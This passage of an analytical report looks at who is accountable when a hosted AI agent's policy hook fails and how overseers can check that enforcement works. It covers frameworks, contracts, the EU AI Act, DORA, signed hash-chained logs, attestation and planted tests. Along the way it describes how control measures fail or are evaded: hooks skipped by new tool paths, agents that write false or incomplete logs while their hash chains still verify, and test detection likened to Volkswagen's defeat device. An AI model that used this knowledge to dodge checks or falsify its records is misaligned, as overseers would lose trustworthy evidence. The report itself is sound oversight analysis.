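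Competition law may also be less help with coding agents. The Commission had leverage over Microsoft because Windows was dominant. Customers of coding agents can choose among several vendors, which gives them some bargaining power but makes it harder for a regulator to use the same argument. The pace is also different, as PatchGuard and Manifest V3 led to years of negotiation, while OpenAI has changed Codex's hooks within weeks.

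The comparison with Windows and Chrome is weakest for agents that run on the vendor's servers. Antivirus makers could inspect Windows on their own machines, see which interfaces Microsoft's products used, and complain if their own products lacked the same access. Someone who disliked Chrome's new rules could install another browser on the same computer. A hosted agent's customer can do neither, because the agent runs on the vendor's machines. Even if the vendor promised outside tools the same access as its own safety checks, the customer would have to trust the vendor's account of what those checks can see.

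## Who is responsible when a control fails, and does responsibility bring control?

A customer that cannot inspect a hosted agent can still ask the vendor to accept responsibility for it in writing. Cloud providers and their customers have divided security duties this way for years, under the shared responsibility model. Most proposals for dividing duties over agents start from that model.

### How the cloud divides security work

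The basic rule in the cloud is that the provider secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Shared Responsibility Model Explained* (2020) says that a company moving applications and data to the cloud hands some security duties to the provider and keeps the rest. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon made a point of teaching its customers and partners about this split.

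The split of responsibility between provider and customer depends on what the customer rents. Suppose a company wants to keep its customer records in the cloud. If it rents a bare virtual machine (infrastructure as a service), the provider looks after the building, the hardware and the software that separates one customer's machine from another's. The company installs and patches the operating system and the database. If it rents a managed database (platform as a service), the provider does that patching too. If it subscribes to a customer-management program (software as a service), the provider runs the whole program, and the company looks after its accounts, its permission settings and the data it puts in.

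In all three cases the company decides who may read the records, but the enforcement point differs. Database software that the company installed blocks forbidden requests on the bare virtual machine, while the provider's code blocks them in the managed database and the finished program. Many cloud customers therefore already own a policy while their provider owns the enforcement point, as they would with a hosted agent.

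### Why customers accept the provider's enforcement

Suppose the company keeps its customer table in a cloud storage service and writes a policy that denies access to everyone outside the sales team. The provider's code applies the policy to each request. The provider could change that code or get it wrong, yet few companies would keep the table elsewhere for that reason.

They have some good reasons for this. The interface is narrow because a program can reach the file only by sending the storage service a request that identifies the requester, the file and the intended action. That information is enough for the service to apply the rule. An agent runtime can act in many more ways, as the gaps in Codex's hook coverage show. A rule such as the two-state email rule also depends on what the agent did earlier.

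A narrow interface is also easier to test. The company can log in as someone from the finance team, try to open the table, and check that access is refused. It can repeat this test every night. It could test a hook by trying to send a forbidden email, but that would cover only one of the agent's possible routes.

Cloud providers also pay outside auditors to examine their controls over several months, and customers can read the reports. These audits cover the controls the provider has described to the auditor, so an agent vendor's customer would need to check whether the hook is among them.

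SoftwareOne (2026), which sells software and cloud services, argues that the cloud model became workable because its layers could be separated. A decade of practice then produced enough case law, contract language and guidance for most organisations to have a good idea of where their duties end, but hooks are too new to have such a record.

Even with these supports, the provider's enforcement can fail. Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for example, read emails that customers' policies had placed off limits. But the supports make it reasonable to depend on the provider for most purposes. Written responsibility is only one of them, and it would be much less useful without the others.

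Agents also don't fit the cloud's layers well. SiliconANGLE argues that the cloud divided responsibility by layer, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. If an agent sends a forbidden email, each company in the chain can blame another.

### CoSAI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group hosted by OASIS, the standards body behind XACML. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In the kind of grid CoSAI uses, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for it.

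CoSAI adds an agent category, Agent-PaaS, to the cloud's categories. It covers platforms such as LangChain Enterprise and CrewAI Enterprise, on which customers build and run their own agents. The customer defines the agent's workflows and boundaries, chooses and configures its tools, and sets the rules for human override. The provider supplies the tool connectors, override mechanisms, monitoring dashboards and the engine that runs the agent.

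Finished products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot belong to another category, AI-SaaS. The provider is also responsible for the application's design, safety systems and orchestration, leaving the customer responsible for configuration and business rules.

Agent vendors helped develop this framework. CoSAI (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors. Staff from Google, Amazon and Anthropic reviewed the text, and people from Anthropic and IBM co-chair the group's technical steering committee. The three lead authors list no large AI vendor as their employer, and CoSAI says the paper does not necessarily represent its members' views. The paper also lists benefits vendors can expect, including faster sales and lower support costs.

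Vendors therefore have an interest in dividing responsibility clearly and in leaving as much of it as possible with the customer. The framework moves accountability towards the vendor as agents become more autonomous, so it doesn't simply serve the second interest.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's model

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and sells training and certificates, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* in June 2026. The model builds on an earlier catalogue of 247 control objectives, which the Alliance had divided among five roles: cloud provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and customer.

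The role closest to a runtime vendor is the orchestrated service provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) defines this provider as a company that supplies AI platforms and orchestration layers. It makes the provider responsible for implementing controls against security, privacy and compliance risks.

Agent 3SRM applies these assignments to the ten layers of an agent system that the Cloud Security Alliance sets out in a companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026). Layers four to seven cover the agent's capacity to act, its environment and its execution, which is where a hook would presumably belong. The top three layers cover only governance and accountability. The model adds an "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does.

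The Alliance also has a stake in the subject, because more companies may want its training and assessments if they adopt its division of duties. It has been expanding its work on agent assurance. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Alliance's April announcements included the acquisition of two specifications for agents and an addition to its STAR for AI programme. The Alliance therefore has a reason to make its model detailed, but no obvious reason to favour vendors over deployers.

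### What the vendors say about themselves

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) distinguishes agents that the customer runs from agents that run on a provider's platform. When an agent runs on a provider's platform, it says, responsibility for securing the service, the infrastructure and the separation between customers often shifts to the provider. The customer still decides who may use the agent, which data it may access and when a person must approve an action.

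OpenAI comes close to promising enforcement in one case. If the platform stores or hands out the credentials an agent uses, the platform is responsible for "protecting and enforcing the access it provides". The customer must constrain, configure and validate the access it grants. OpenAI also says whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome.

In the email example, the platform might hold the credential for the company's mail account. If the agent used that credential to open a mailbox the company had never connected, the platform would have failed in its stated duty. But the forbidden email is sent from an account the agent is allowed to use. It breaks a rule about the recipient and the session's history, and OpenAI doesn't say whether "access" covers such rules.

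In its March statement to the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) separates the model, its tools, the harness and the execution environment. It calls the harness the natural place for logs and hooks, because every action passes through it, but says that security is "ultimately enforced" in the execution environment, through measures such as sandboxes and limits on network traffic. Anthropic therefore presents hooks mainly as a means of observation. This is sound engineering, and it matches the kernel tests, in which runtime checks missed actions that a lower layer could detect. But when the vendor hosts the agent, the execution environment can also belong to the vendor, so a customer who follows this advice may only exchange one of the vendor's controls for another.

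In the same submission, Anthropic says controls in individual products are harder to standardise from outside than model robustness. It advises the agency to set standards for these controls only if it can keep pace with the products and explain what the standards would add. This concern is reasonable because hooks change quickly, but a vendor also benefits when customers have no standard by which to judge its hook.

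Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that the company's safeguards "are not a guarantee" and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, assigns responsibility more directly in *Zero risk isn't the job*, writing that when an employee uses a personal agent such as Claude Cowork, the person at the keyboard is accountable for the outcome.

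Yet Anthropic's software enforces many of the limits on that agent. In Cowork's remote sessions, the agent runs in a sandbox on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure. Administrators can remove individual actions, such as deleting or sending, from the agent's list of tools, and can switch off all connections to outside services at once. These controls are useful, and for a cautious company removing "send" might be better than any hook, but they are still settings in the vendor's system. Clinton adds that the company can receive a stream of Cowork's tool calls for its own monitoring, but that as of July Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs.

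The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, leaves the vendor's responsibilities least defined. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement. It says model developers can anticipate how others will use their models and work on defences against hidden instructions, while deployers can sandbox agents, restrict access and keep audit logs. It describes companies that supply harnesses but assigns them no duties. The Forum says guidance should follow the layers each party directly controls, and by that standard it should have assigned the enforcement duties to the harness supplier.

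### One failed hook under two frameworks

Suppose a company has correctly connected its policy service to a hook in a vendor-hosted agent, and the service denies outside emails from any session that has read the customer table. The vendor then updates the runtime, and the new version sends email through a new internal tool that doesn't trigger the hook. An employee asks for a sales summary, and the agent reads the customer table and emails it to a partner firm. The policy service would have denied the email, but it never received a request.

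CoSAI assigns responsibility according to what the company bought. If the agent is a finished product, the vendor is also the application's developer, and CoSAI makes the vendor responsible for safety systems and orchestration. The company had to supply the business rule, which it did, so in that case the vendor is accountable for the failed check.

The answer is less clear if the company built its own agent on the vendor's platform. CoSAI gives platform vendors "primary responsibility" for safety controls around tool execution and gives the application's developer, here the company, a supporting role. But CoSAI's grid for application safety systems makes the developer accountable and gives the platform vendor only a supporting role. One could reconcile the two by having the vendor supply a working hook and the company answer for the system as a whole, but in a dispute over this leak, each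 side could still cite CoSAI in its favor.

CoSAI also ties accountability to six levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5. If a person actively monitors the agent (L3), the developer is accountable for its behaviour, and the platform vendor is responsible for providing reliable boundary enforcement. If people handle only exceptions or review the work afterwards (L4 and L5), the vendor and the developer share accountability. CoSAI therefore departs from its rule of one accountable party for the agents that work with the least supervision.

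CoSAI works through a similar leak, in which hidden instructions make a customer-service chatbot expose personal data. It divides responsibility for the failure among the model provider, the cloud platform, the application developer and the deploying organisation. The example has no separate runtime vendor, so it gives no guidance on who is responsible when a hook fails to fire.

Agent 3SRM makes the Agent Owner accountable for all the agent's actions, and the owner cannot pass that accountability on. Here the owner is most naturally the company that deployed the agent. The vendor, as the orchestrated service provider, was responsible for implementing controls and may have failed in that duty, but the company is accountable for the leak either way.

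| | CoSAI | Agent 3SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to make the check work | The vendor for a finished product; disputed between vendor and deployer for an agent built on a platform | The vendor, as orchestrated service provider |
| Who answers for the leak | The vendor, the deployer or both, depending on the product and the level of autonomy | The Agent Owner, most naturally the deployer |
| What the vendor owes the deployer | Left to contracts, regulation and company policy | No remedy in the Alliance's summary of the model |

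A single accountable owner gives people whose records leak somebody to complain to, and the deployer chose to give the agent access to their data. Courts may well hold the deployer responsible too. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but lost and had to pay $812.02.

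But neither framework gives the deployer any power over the hook. After the leak, only the vendor can repair the runtime, whoever is accountable. The company can stop using the agent, take away its email tool or add a check in its own mail server, but it could already do all of that before anyone named it the owner.

Making the vendor accountable would at least put the duty on the party able to meet it. But this would change the vendor's behaviour only if failure had consequences for the vendor, and CoSAI says its framework "does not define consequences for accountability failures". CoSAI tells organisations to set those consequences in their contracts, and for the most autonomous agents it recommends clauses that hold the platform vendor accountable. The effect of assigning responsibility therefore depends largely on which contract terms vendors will accept.

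### The supplier controls, the customer pays

Lawyers who read these contracts doubt that vendors accept much responsibility in them. The law firm Clifford Chance makes the best-known version of this complaint in *Agentic AI* (10 February 2026), arguing that the supplier controls whether an agent stays within its permissions while the customer bears the legal consequences.

Clifford Chance writes that the supplier controls, "to a large degree", whether the agent keeps to the permissions the customer has set, and that the customer "absorbs the compliance consequences" if the agent's behaviour breaks the law. The firm calls this a contradiction in "many" technology agreements. Its article is based on the firm's knowledge of such agreements and cites no sample of contracts or court decision.

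The contradiction comes from several ordinary contract clauses. Suppliers typically provide hosted software "as is", without promising that it is accurate or fit for a purpose. When they promise to cover claims by third parties, those claims usually concern intellectual property. They exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer has paid. Clifford Chance says that a customer who configured the agent correctly may still bear all the liability, which is the position of the company in the example.

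Suppose the company pays the vendor €50,000 a year, and the leak costs it €2 million in legal fees, notices to customers and lost business. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the company can recover at most 2.5% of its loss. It may recover less, because part of the loss is lost profit, which the contract probably excludes.

Two other firms describe the same pattern. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* says that suppliers' indemnities tend to cover specific issues such as intellectual property, but not broader harm such as data exfiltration. The firm expects contracts to include broad exclusions for an agent's erroneous actions. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* traces the problem to contracts that assume AI produces an output and a person then decides what to do with it. All three firms sell advice on such contracts, so they have a reason to stress the gap, but their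 descriptions agree with each other and with the vendors' own statements that the deployer is responsible for the outcome.

Vendors also have a case for limiting their liability. A vendor that sells the same agent to thousands of companies doesn't know which of them will connect it to sensitive data such as medical records. The customer chooses the data, tools and permissions, and so has the most influence over how bad a failure can be. Nobody can yet promise that a model will never follow hidden instructions. A vendor that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge every customer enough to cover the riskiest ones. Clifford Chance itself acknowledges that customers often accept less favorable liability terms in return for a lower price.

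That defence is much stronger for the model than for the hook. A model's behaviour is hard to predict, but the code that calls a hook before each email is ordinary software that the vendor can test before every release. The customer can do little to make that code work. Yet a broad exclusion for "erroneous actions carried out by an AI agent", to use Bristows' description, could cover both a model that misread a request and a runtime that skipped the customer's check. A vendor could keep the exclusion for model errors and accept liability for skipped checks without taking on the risk of unpredictable model behaviour.

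Clifford Chance also says that older contracts tend to omit the rights to obtain logs, to suspend or override the agent in real time, and to get the supplier's help in an investigation. The first two correspond to powers in the ownership test, because they let the customer see what happened and switch the agent off. A contract can therefore transfer some control along with responsibility. But a right to the logs of a skipped check would help the company only after the email had been sent.

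Large customers have the best chance of winning such terms. Clifford Chance thinks they may be able to negotiate warranties, higher liability caps and audit rights for expensive or custom-built agents, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. It expects suppliers to offer more as the market matures, as they did with hosted software. That is plausible, but smaller companies would have to wait for better terms.

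### What the EU's AI Act adds

Legislation could give every customer a right that only large ones can now negotiate. In the EU's AI Act, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 25 on supply chains and Article 26 on deployers bear on the problem. Their main duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that emails sales summaries would normally fall outside that category, so these articles would usually not help the company in the example.

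The duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate, those people must be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

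Suppose an agent screens job applicants and sends rejection letters. A hook that holds each letter until a recruiter approves it would be one way to meet Article 14. But the provider might also comply with a review screen and a stop button, without letting the deployer connect its own code. Because the article is about oversight by people, it is a weak basis for demanding that the runtime enforce an automatic "deny" from a policy service.

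Article 26 requires the employer in this example, as the deployer, to use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk. The employer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those it controls. With a hosted agent, the vendor may control most of the logs, and then the vendor has a similar duty to keep them. The EU has matched the log-keeping duty to each party's control, which most of the contracts don't do, but it has not given the deployer more control.

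Article 25 comes closest to a right to a hook. It covers companies that turn someone else's AI into a high-risk system. If an employer uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants, the employer can legally become the provider, with all the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The original vendor must then cooperate and give the reasonably expected technical access. However, a vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating, possibly in a single sentence of its terms, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

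Article 25 also requires a company that builds a high-risk system on a vendor's runtime to have a written agreement with the vendor. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. If the builder cannot provide effective oversight without a hook, it has a good argument that the agreement should include one. The two sides still have to negotiate what the hook covers and what happens when it fails. This requirement does not apply to most suppliers of free and open-source tools, whose customers can at least change the code themselves.

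### Audit and exit rights in finance

EU financial firms already have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Like Agent 3SRM, DORA holds a firm that buys in technology services fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. But DORA also prescribes what the firm must obtain from its suppliers.

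Every contract for a technology service must describe the service and its expected level, protect the firm's data, and oblige the supplier to help with incidents at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. Contracts for services that support a "critical or important" function must also set precise performance targets and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its service. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisor must have the right to inspect the supplier. The firm must also have an exit plan, with a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere.

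If the customer portal counts as a critical or important function under DORA, and the coding agent as a service that supports it, the insurer with the release gate in Claude Code could write that gate into its contract with the vendor. The contract might set a target that the hook runs before every production release and that the vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the hook. The insurer could then audit the vendor's release tests. DORA also requires that the insurer be able to terminate the contract if it finds serious weaknesses in the vendor's security.

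These rights give the insurer bargaining power that Clifford Chance's typical customer lacks. An insurer cannot lawfully sign a contract without the required terms, so a vendor that refuses them for critical work loses the whole regulated market. This is the clearest case in which responsibility brings some control, because the law that makes the insurer responsible also requires it to secure access and a way out.

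Even DORA gives no right to a working hook. It requires performance targets but lets the parties decide what the targets measure, so a vendor could comply with an uptime target alone. If an inspection would affect the vendor's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance, such as a shared audit or a certificate, but this may not cover the hook. Many agents will support non-critical functions, for which DORA's stronger terms are optional.

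The exit right is most useful when a better supplier is available, but in mid-2026 the insurer's gate would have worked less well in Codex than in Claude Code. The insurer may gain more from a ticket check in its own production server, which it could add without a vendor's consent.

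## Can an overseer verify enforcement that it does not control?

An insurer with audit rights over its agent vendor still has to decide what evidence to ask for. It wants to know whether the hook ran before every production release, but the vendor wrote the hook and may keep the only record of its runs. The insurer could ask for signed logs, have the hardware report which software is running, attempt forbidden releases, or compare the vendor's log with the insurer's own records.

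### Receipts and hash chains

Errico's receipts are meant to reveal later changes to the record. They rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find a different text with the same one. The issuer signs the receipt with a secret key, so others can confirm where it came from.

A signature protects one receipt but not the collection, because whoever stores the receipts could delete one without leaving a trace. A hash chain addresses this by including each entry's fingerprint in the next entry. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, the fingerprints are

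h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

The chain below comes from an imaginary agent session. Real fingerprints are much longer than these.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the customer table, allowed | None | 4c |
| 2 | Agent emails a partner firm, allowed | 4c | a9 |
| 3 | Agent emails a colleague, allowed | a9 | 17 |

Entry 2 is evidence of a leak. Suppose someone at the vendor later changes "a partner firm" to "a colleague" in that entry. The fingerprint of entry 2 changes from a9 to e2, but entry 3 still contains a9, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the break. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that uses such a chain. The system can also erase the encrypted contents of old entries without breaking the chain, which helps companies that must delete personal data.

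The person who altered entry 2 could also recalculate entry 3, which would make the chain consistent again. The vendor holds the log's signing key, so the new signatures would be valid. The customer could detect the change only if someone outside the vendor had kept the old final fingerprint, 17.

Now suppose the email to the partner went out through a tool that doesn't trigger the hook, and the runtime didn't record it. The log contains only the database read and the email to the colleague. Its fingerprints still match and its signatures are still valid, because nobody has altered the log.

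*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this limit by comparing two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends a third email that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot soundly confirm or reject the claim that a person approved every email. Signatures and hash chains don't change that.

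In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs aider left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, but the hash chain verified in all 28.

Records can also be incomplete without bad intent. In one set of 28 runs, the unmodified research agent SWE-agent saved 19 records with missing tool calls. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several at once, SWE-agent asks it to try again and logs neither the original reply nor the rejection. Nothing in the record shows the gap. Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime.

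### Publishing the log's fingerprint

Someone besides the vendor has to hold the log's old final fingerprint. A vendor could also keep two versions of its log and show one to its customer and the other to a regulator. The vendor can address both problems by giving outside witnesses a signed summary of the log, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.

A witness compares each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted and signs only if the new log extends the old one. If the vendor rewrites entry 2 after a witness has signed, the next checkpoint fails the comparison. To show two parties different versions of the log, the vendor would have to hide each version from every witness the other party might consult. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) reports collecting signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds,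 so using many witnesses is technically feasible.

*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, adapts the method to private records such as agent receipts. The witness receives only the checkpoint, which reveals how many entries the log has but not what they contain. The log's owner must announce how often it will publish checkpoints, so that others can notice if one is missing. A witness run by the owner doesn't count.

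Frequent checkpoints matter because the vendor can still rewrite anything it has added since the last one. If checkpoints are an hour apart, the vendor has about an hour to alter an entry. A customer could act as a witness by storing each checkpoint on its own server, which would cost almost nothing.

According to Mih, witnesses can establish that entries existed by a certain time and that nobody has since removed or reordered them, but not that an entry is true, that the vendor recorded every action, or that the vendor keeps no hidden second log. In the email case, witnesses would stop the vendor from covering up a leak that its runtime had recorded, but they would not reveal a leak that the runtime had missed.

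### Attestation

A complete log would be more likely if the customer knew that the vendor was running a runtime with a working hook. When the vendor hosts the agent, the customer can't inspect the machine, but the machine's hardware may be able to report on its software. This is remote attestation, and it has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the program loads into a protected area of the machine, the hardware calculates its fingerprint.
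2. **Signed quote.** The hardware puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that the machine's operator can't extract. A certificate from the hardware's maker, or from the cloud provider, vouches for the key.
3. **Comparison.** The customer checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with one calculated from the published software. If they match, the machine loaded that software.

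*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to a safety check on a hosted agent. The developer may want to keep the agent's instructions secret, so only the safety check and the program around it are public. That program loads the private agent, passes its inputs and outputs through the check, and gets a quote from the hardware. The quote contains the program's fingerprint, m, and a second fingerprint, d = H(x, r), calculated from the user's request x and the agent's response r. The second fingerprint ties the quote to a particular response, so the developer can't reuse an old quote for a response that skipped the check.

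The researchers made 210 attempts to cheat by changing a line of the safety check, a byte of the quote, or the response, and verification caught them all. Running the agent in the protected area made its responses and checks 25–38% slower. It also required renting a machine that cost about 18 times as much per hour as the smallest one that could have run the agent without that protection. That overhead is high for a casual chatbot but could be reasonable for an agent that handles customer records.

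### Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a much larger scale. Since 2024, requests too demanding for an iPhone have gone to servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. The aim is to keep requests private, even from Apple's own staff. But Apple had to convince outsiders that its servers run the software it has described, which is the same problem an agent vendor faces.

According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple publishes the fingerprint of every software release in a public log that it can't edit without detection. Before sending a request, the phone obtains attestations from several servers and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to study, within 90 days of adding it to the log or once relevant updates are available.

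This is stronger than giving the customer an attestation report to read later, because a server with unlisted software never receives a readable request. A company could do something similar with a hosted agent by keeping the password to the customer database on its own systems and releasing it only to a runtime whose fingerprint matched a version the company had approved. The vendor could still change its runtime, but the changed version would lose access to the data until the company approved it.

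In the original design, Apple made the chips and wrote both the server software and the phone software that compares the fingerprints. Outside researchers can examine much of this, but someone who distrusts Apple still has to rely on Apple hardware to report accurately on Apple software. Google's *Private AI Compute* uses remote attestation but has a similar weakness, because it runs entirely on Google's own technology.

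Apple's newer arrangement reduces this dependence. In June 2026, Apple said it would run some requests on Google Cloud (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). These servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and a Google security chip, all with attestation features. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent companies must attest to the software. One dishonest or careless chip maker therefore could not defeat the check alone. Apple still decides which software its phones will accept, and it planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

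The hardware can also fail. Researchers have found weaknesses in several makers' protected areas in recent years. Attackers with physical access to the machine are especially hard to stop, and for hosted agents, the vendor or its cloud provider has that access. Apple says it does not rely on these hardware features alone. It photographs its own servers' components before sealing them and keeps a public-style ledger of the Google machines it uses.

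### The right code can still miss an action

Even perfect attestation shows only which program the machine loaded. SWE-agent's faulty records came from the official, unmodified program, which would have passed attestation. A copy of Codex from mid-2026 would also pass, even though its hook didn't cover web search. Someone would still have to verify, for each release, that no code path bypasses the hook.

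The measurement can also miss settings and anything loaded later. In Jin and colleagues' design, the private agent loads after the measurement, so the quote doesn't cover it. If the agent could run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the safety check. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to add only text instructions, which would prevent this but would also rule out many useful agents. In an agent runtime, a setting that makes the hook fail open could also let an agent bypass the check if the fingerprint doesn't include that setting.

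The check itself may also be poor. One of the safety filters in the experiment caught only 54% of the unsafe content in its test. A user could receive valid proof that this filter had run on an answer, even if the filter had wrongly approved that answer. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes to attest behaviour instead. Its system, for agents on shared supercomputers, certifies whether the actions it observed were consistent with the agent's authorised job. That is closer to what an overseer wants to know, but the problem of coverage remains because the certificate doesn't cover actions the system did not observe.

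### Planted tests

An overseer can test a control's behaviour more directly by attempting forbidden actions and counting how many get through. Suppose a company fills a copy of its customer table with invented people and has its agent read it. The company then has the agent try to email 300 extracts to an outside mailbox that the company secretly owns, and the control blocks all 300.

If the control missed a share p of forbidden actions, the chance of it blocking n in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A control that misses 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than one time in twenty, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

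A quick approximation for the upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications with a new operation and might conclude that there is no risk. The approximation works well when n is more than about 30. To get the limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one of the 300 emails had got through, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

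A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because if an attacker can make the agent attempt 1,000 forbidden emails, a control that passes this test could still let about ten through. The company also has to check that the control did the blocking. If the model declines to write an email, the hook has nothing to stop, so that attempt doesn't count as a test of the control.

The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests resemble real forbidden actions. If all 300 use the email tool, they don't show whether uploads through a shell command are blocked. The company could instead send 60 tests through each of five routes, but the limit for any single route would then be about 5%. It also can't test routes it hasn't thought of, and the ones nobody thought of are the most likely to lack a check.

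The second assumption is that the system treats tests and real actions alike.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators relied on this assumption for years. They measured exhaust in a laboratory while the car followed a fixed driving routine, and approved the model if the results were within the limits.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) exposed the problem in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them around California to measure nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The same two cars had passed in the laboratory, with 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre against a limit of about 0.043. The first car's road emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory result.

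The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They drove with warm engines, which should have lowered the emissions. The third car mostly stayed within the limit but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads.

The report didn't name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars' software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only then. The agency found such software in about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016, some of which emitted up to 40 times the limit. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

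More laboratory tests would not have helped. If the regulator had run 300 and every car had passed, the formula would have given the same high-confidence result, because it has no term for a system that detects the test. Attestation alone would not have helped either, since the car ran the same software on the road and in the laboratory. Someone would have had to read the code and find the part that detected a test.

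The road study worked because the researchers measured ordinary driving with their own instruments. It was also cheap, with an award of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

An agent vendor could recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen did, at least for a hosted agent, because it can read every request. Test accounts, invented names and 300 similar emails in one afternoon would all reveal the test. The vendor might also treat tests differently without meaning to, for example if it releases updates to some customers first and the auditor's account is among them.

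An overseer can make tests harder to recognise by using ordinary employees' accounts, spreading the attempts over months and copying the style of real requests. It would also help if requests arrived without the user's identity, as they do on Apple's servers, because that makes it hard to single anyone out. An agent vendor can't fully copy this, because its runtime must identify the company to apply the right policy, but the vendor could avoid learning which of that company's sessions are tests.

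### Comparing two records

The road study's approach also works for agents. The overseer compares the control's log with a record of real activity from a source the overseer owns. Toyoda and colleagues did this by checking each control's log against a separate sensor in the kernel.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm says "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check this, the firm has to specify which emails and period it means, what counts as approval, and which records would show whether the claim is true. The revised claim is that, for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a person had already approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outside email must pass through each keep records.

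For one email, the records from the agent, the gateway and the permission server all agree, so it complied. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window and the gateway's record shows that the email went to a press address, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the permission server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the confirmation.

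The auditor then compares the totals. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it contains three emails, while the gateway shows four. No inspection of the agent's log could have revealed the fourth. The extra email still doesn't prove that the agent broke the rule, because people at the firm use the same email account. A company can avoid this uncertainty by giving its agent an account that nobody else uses.

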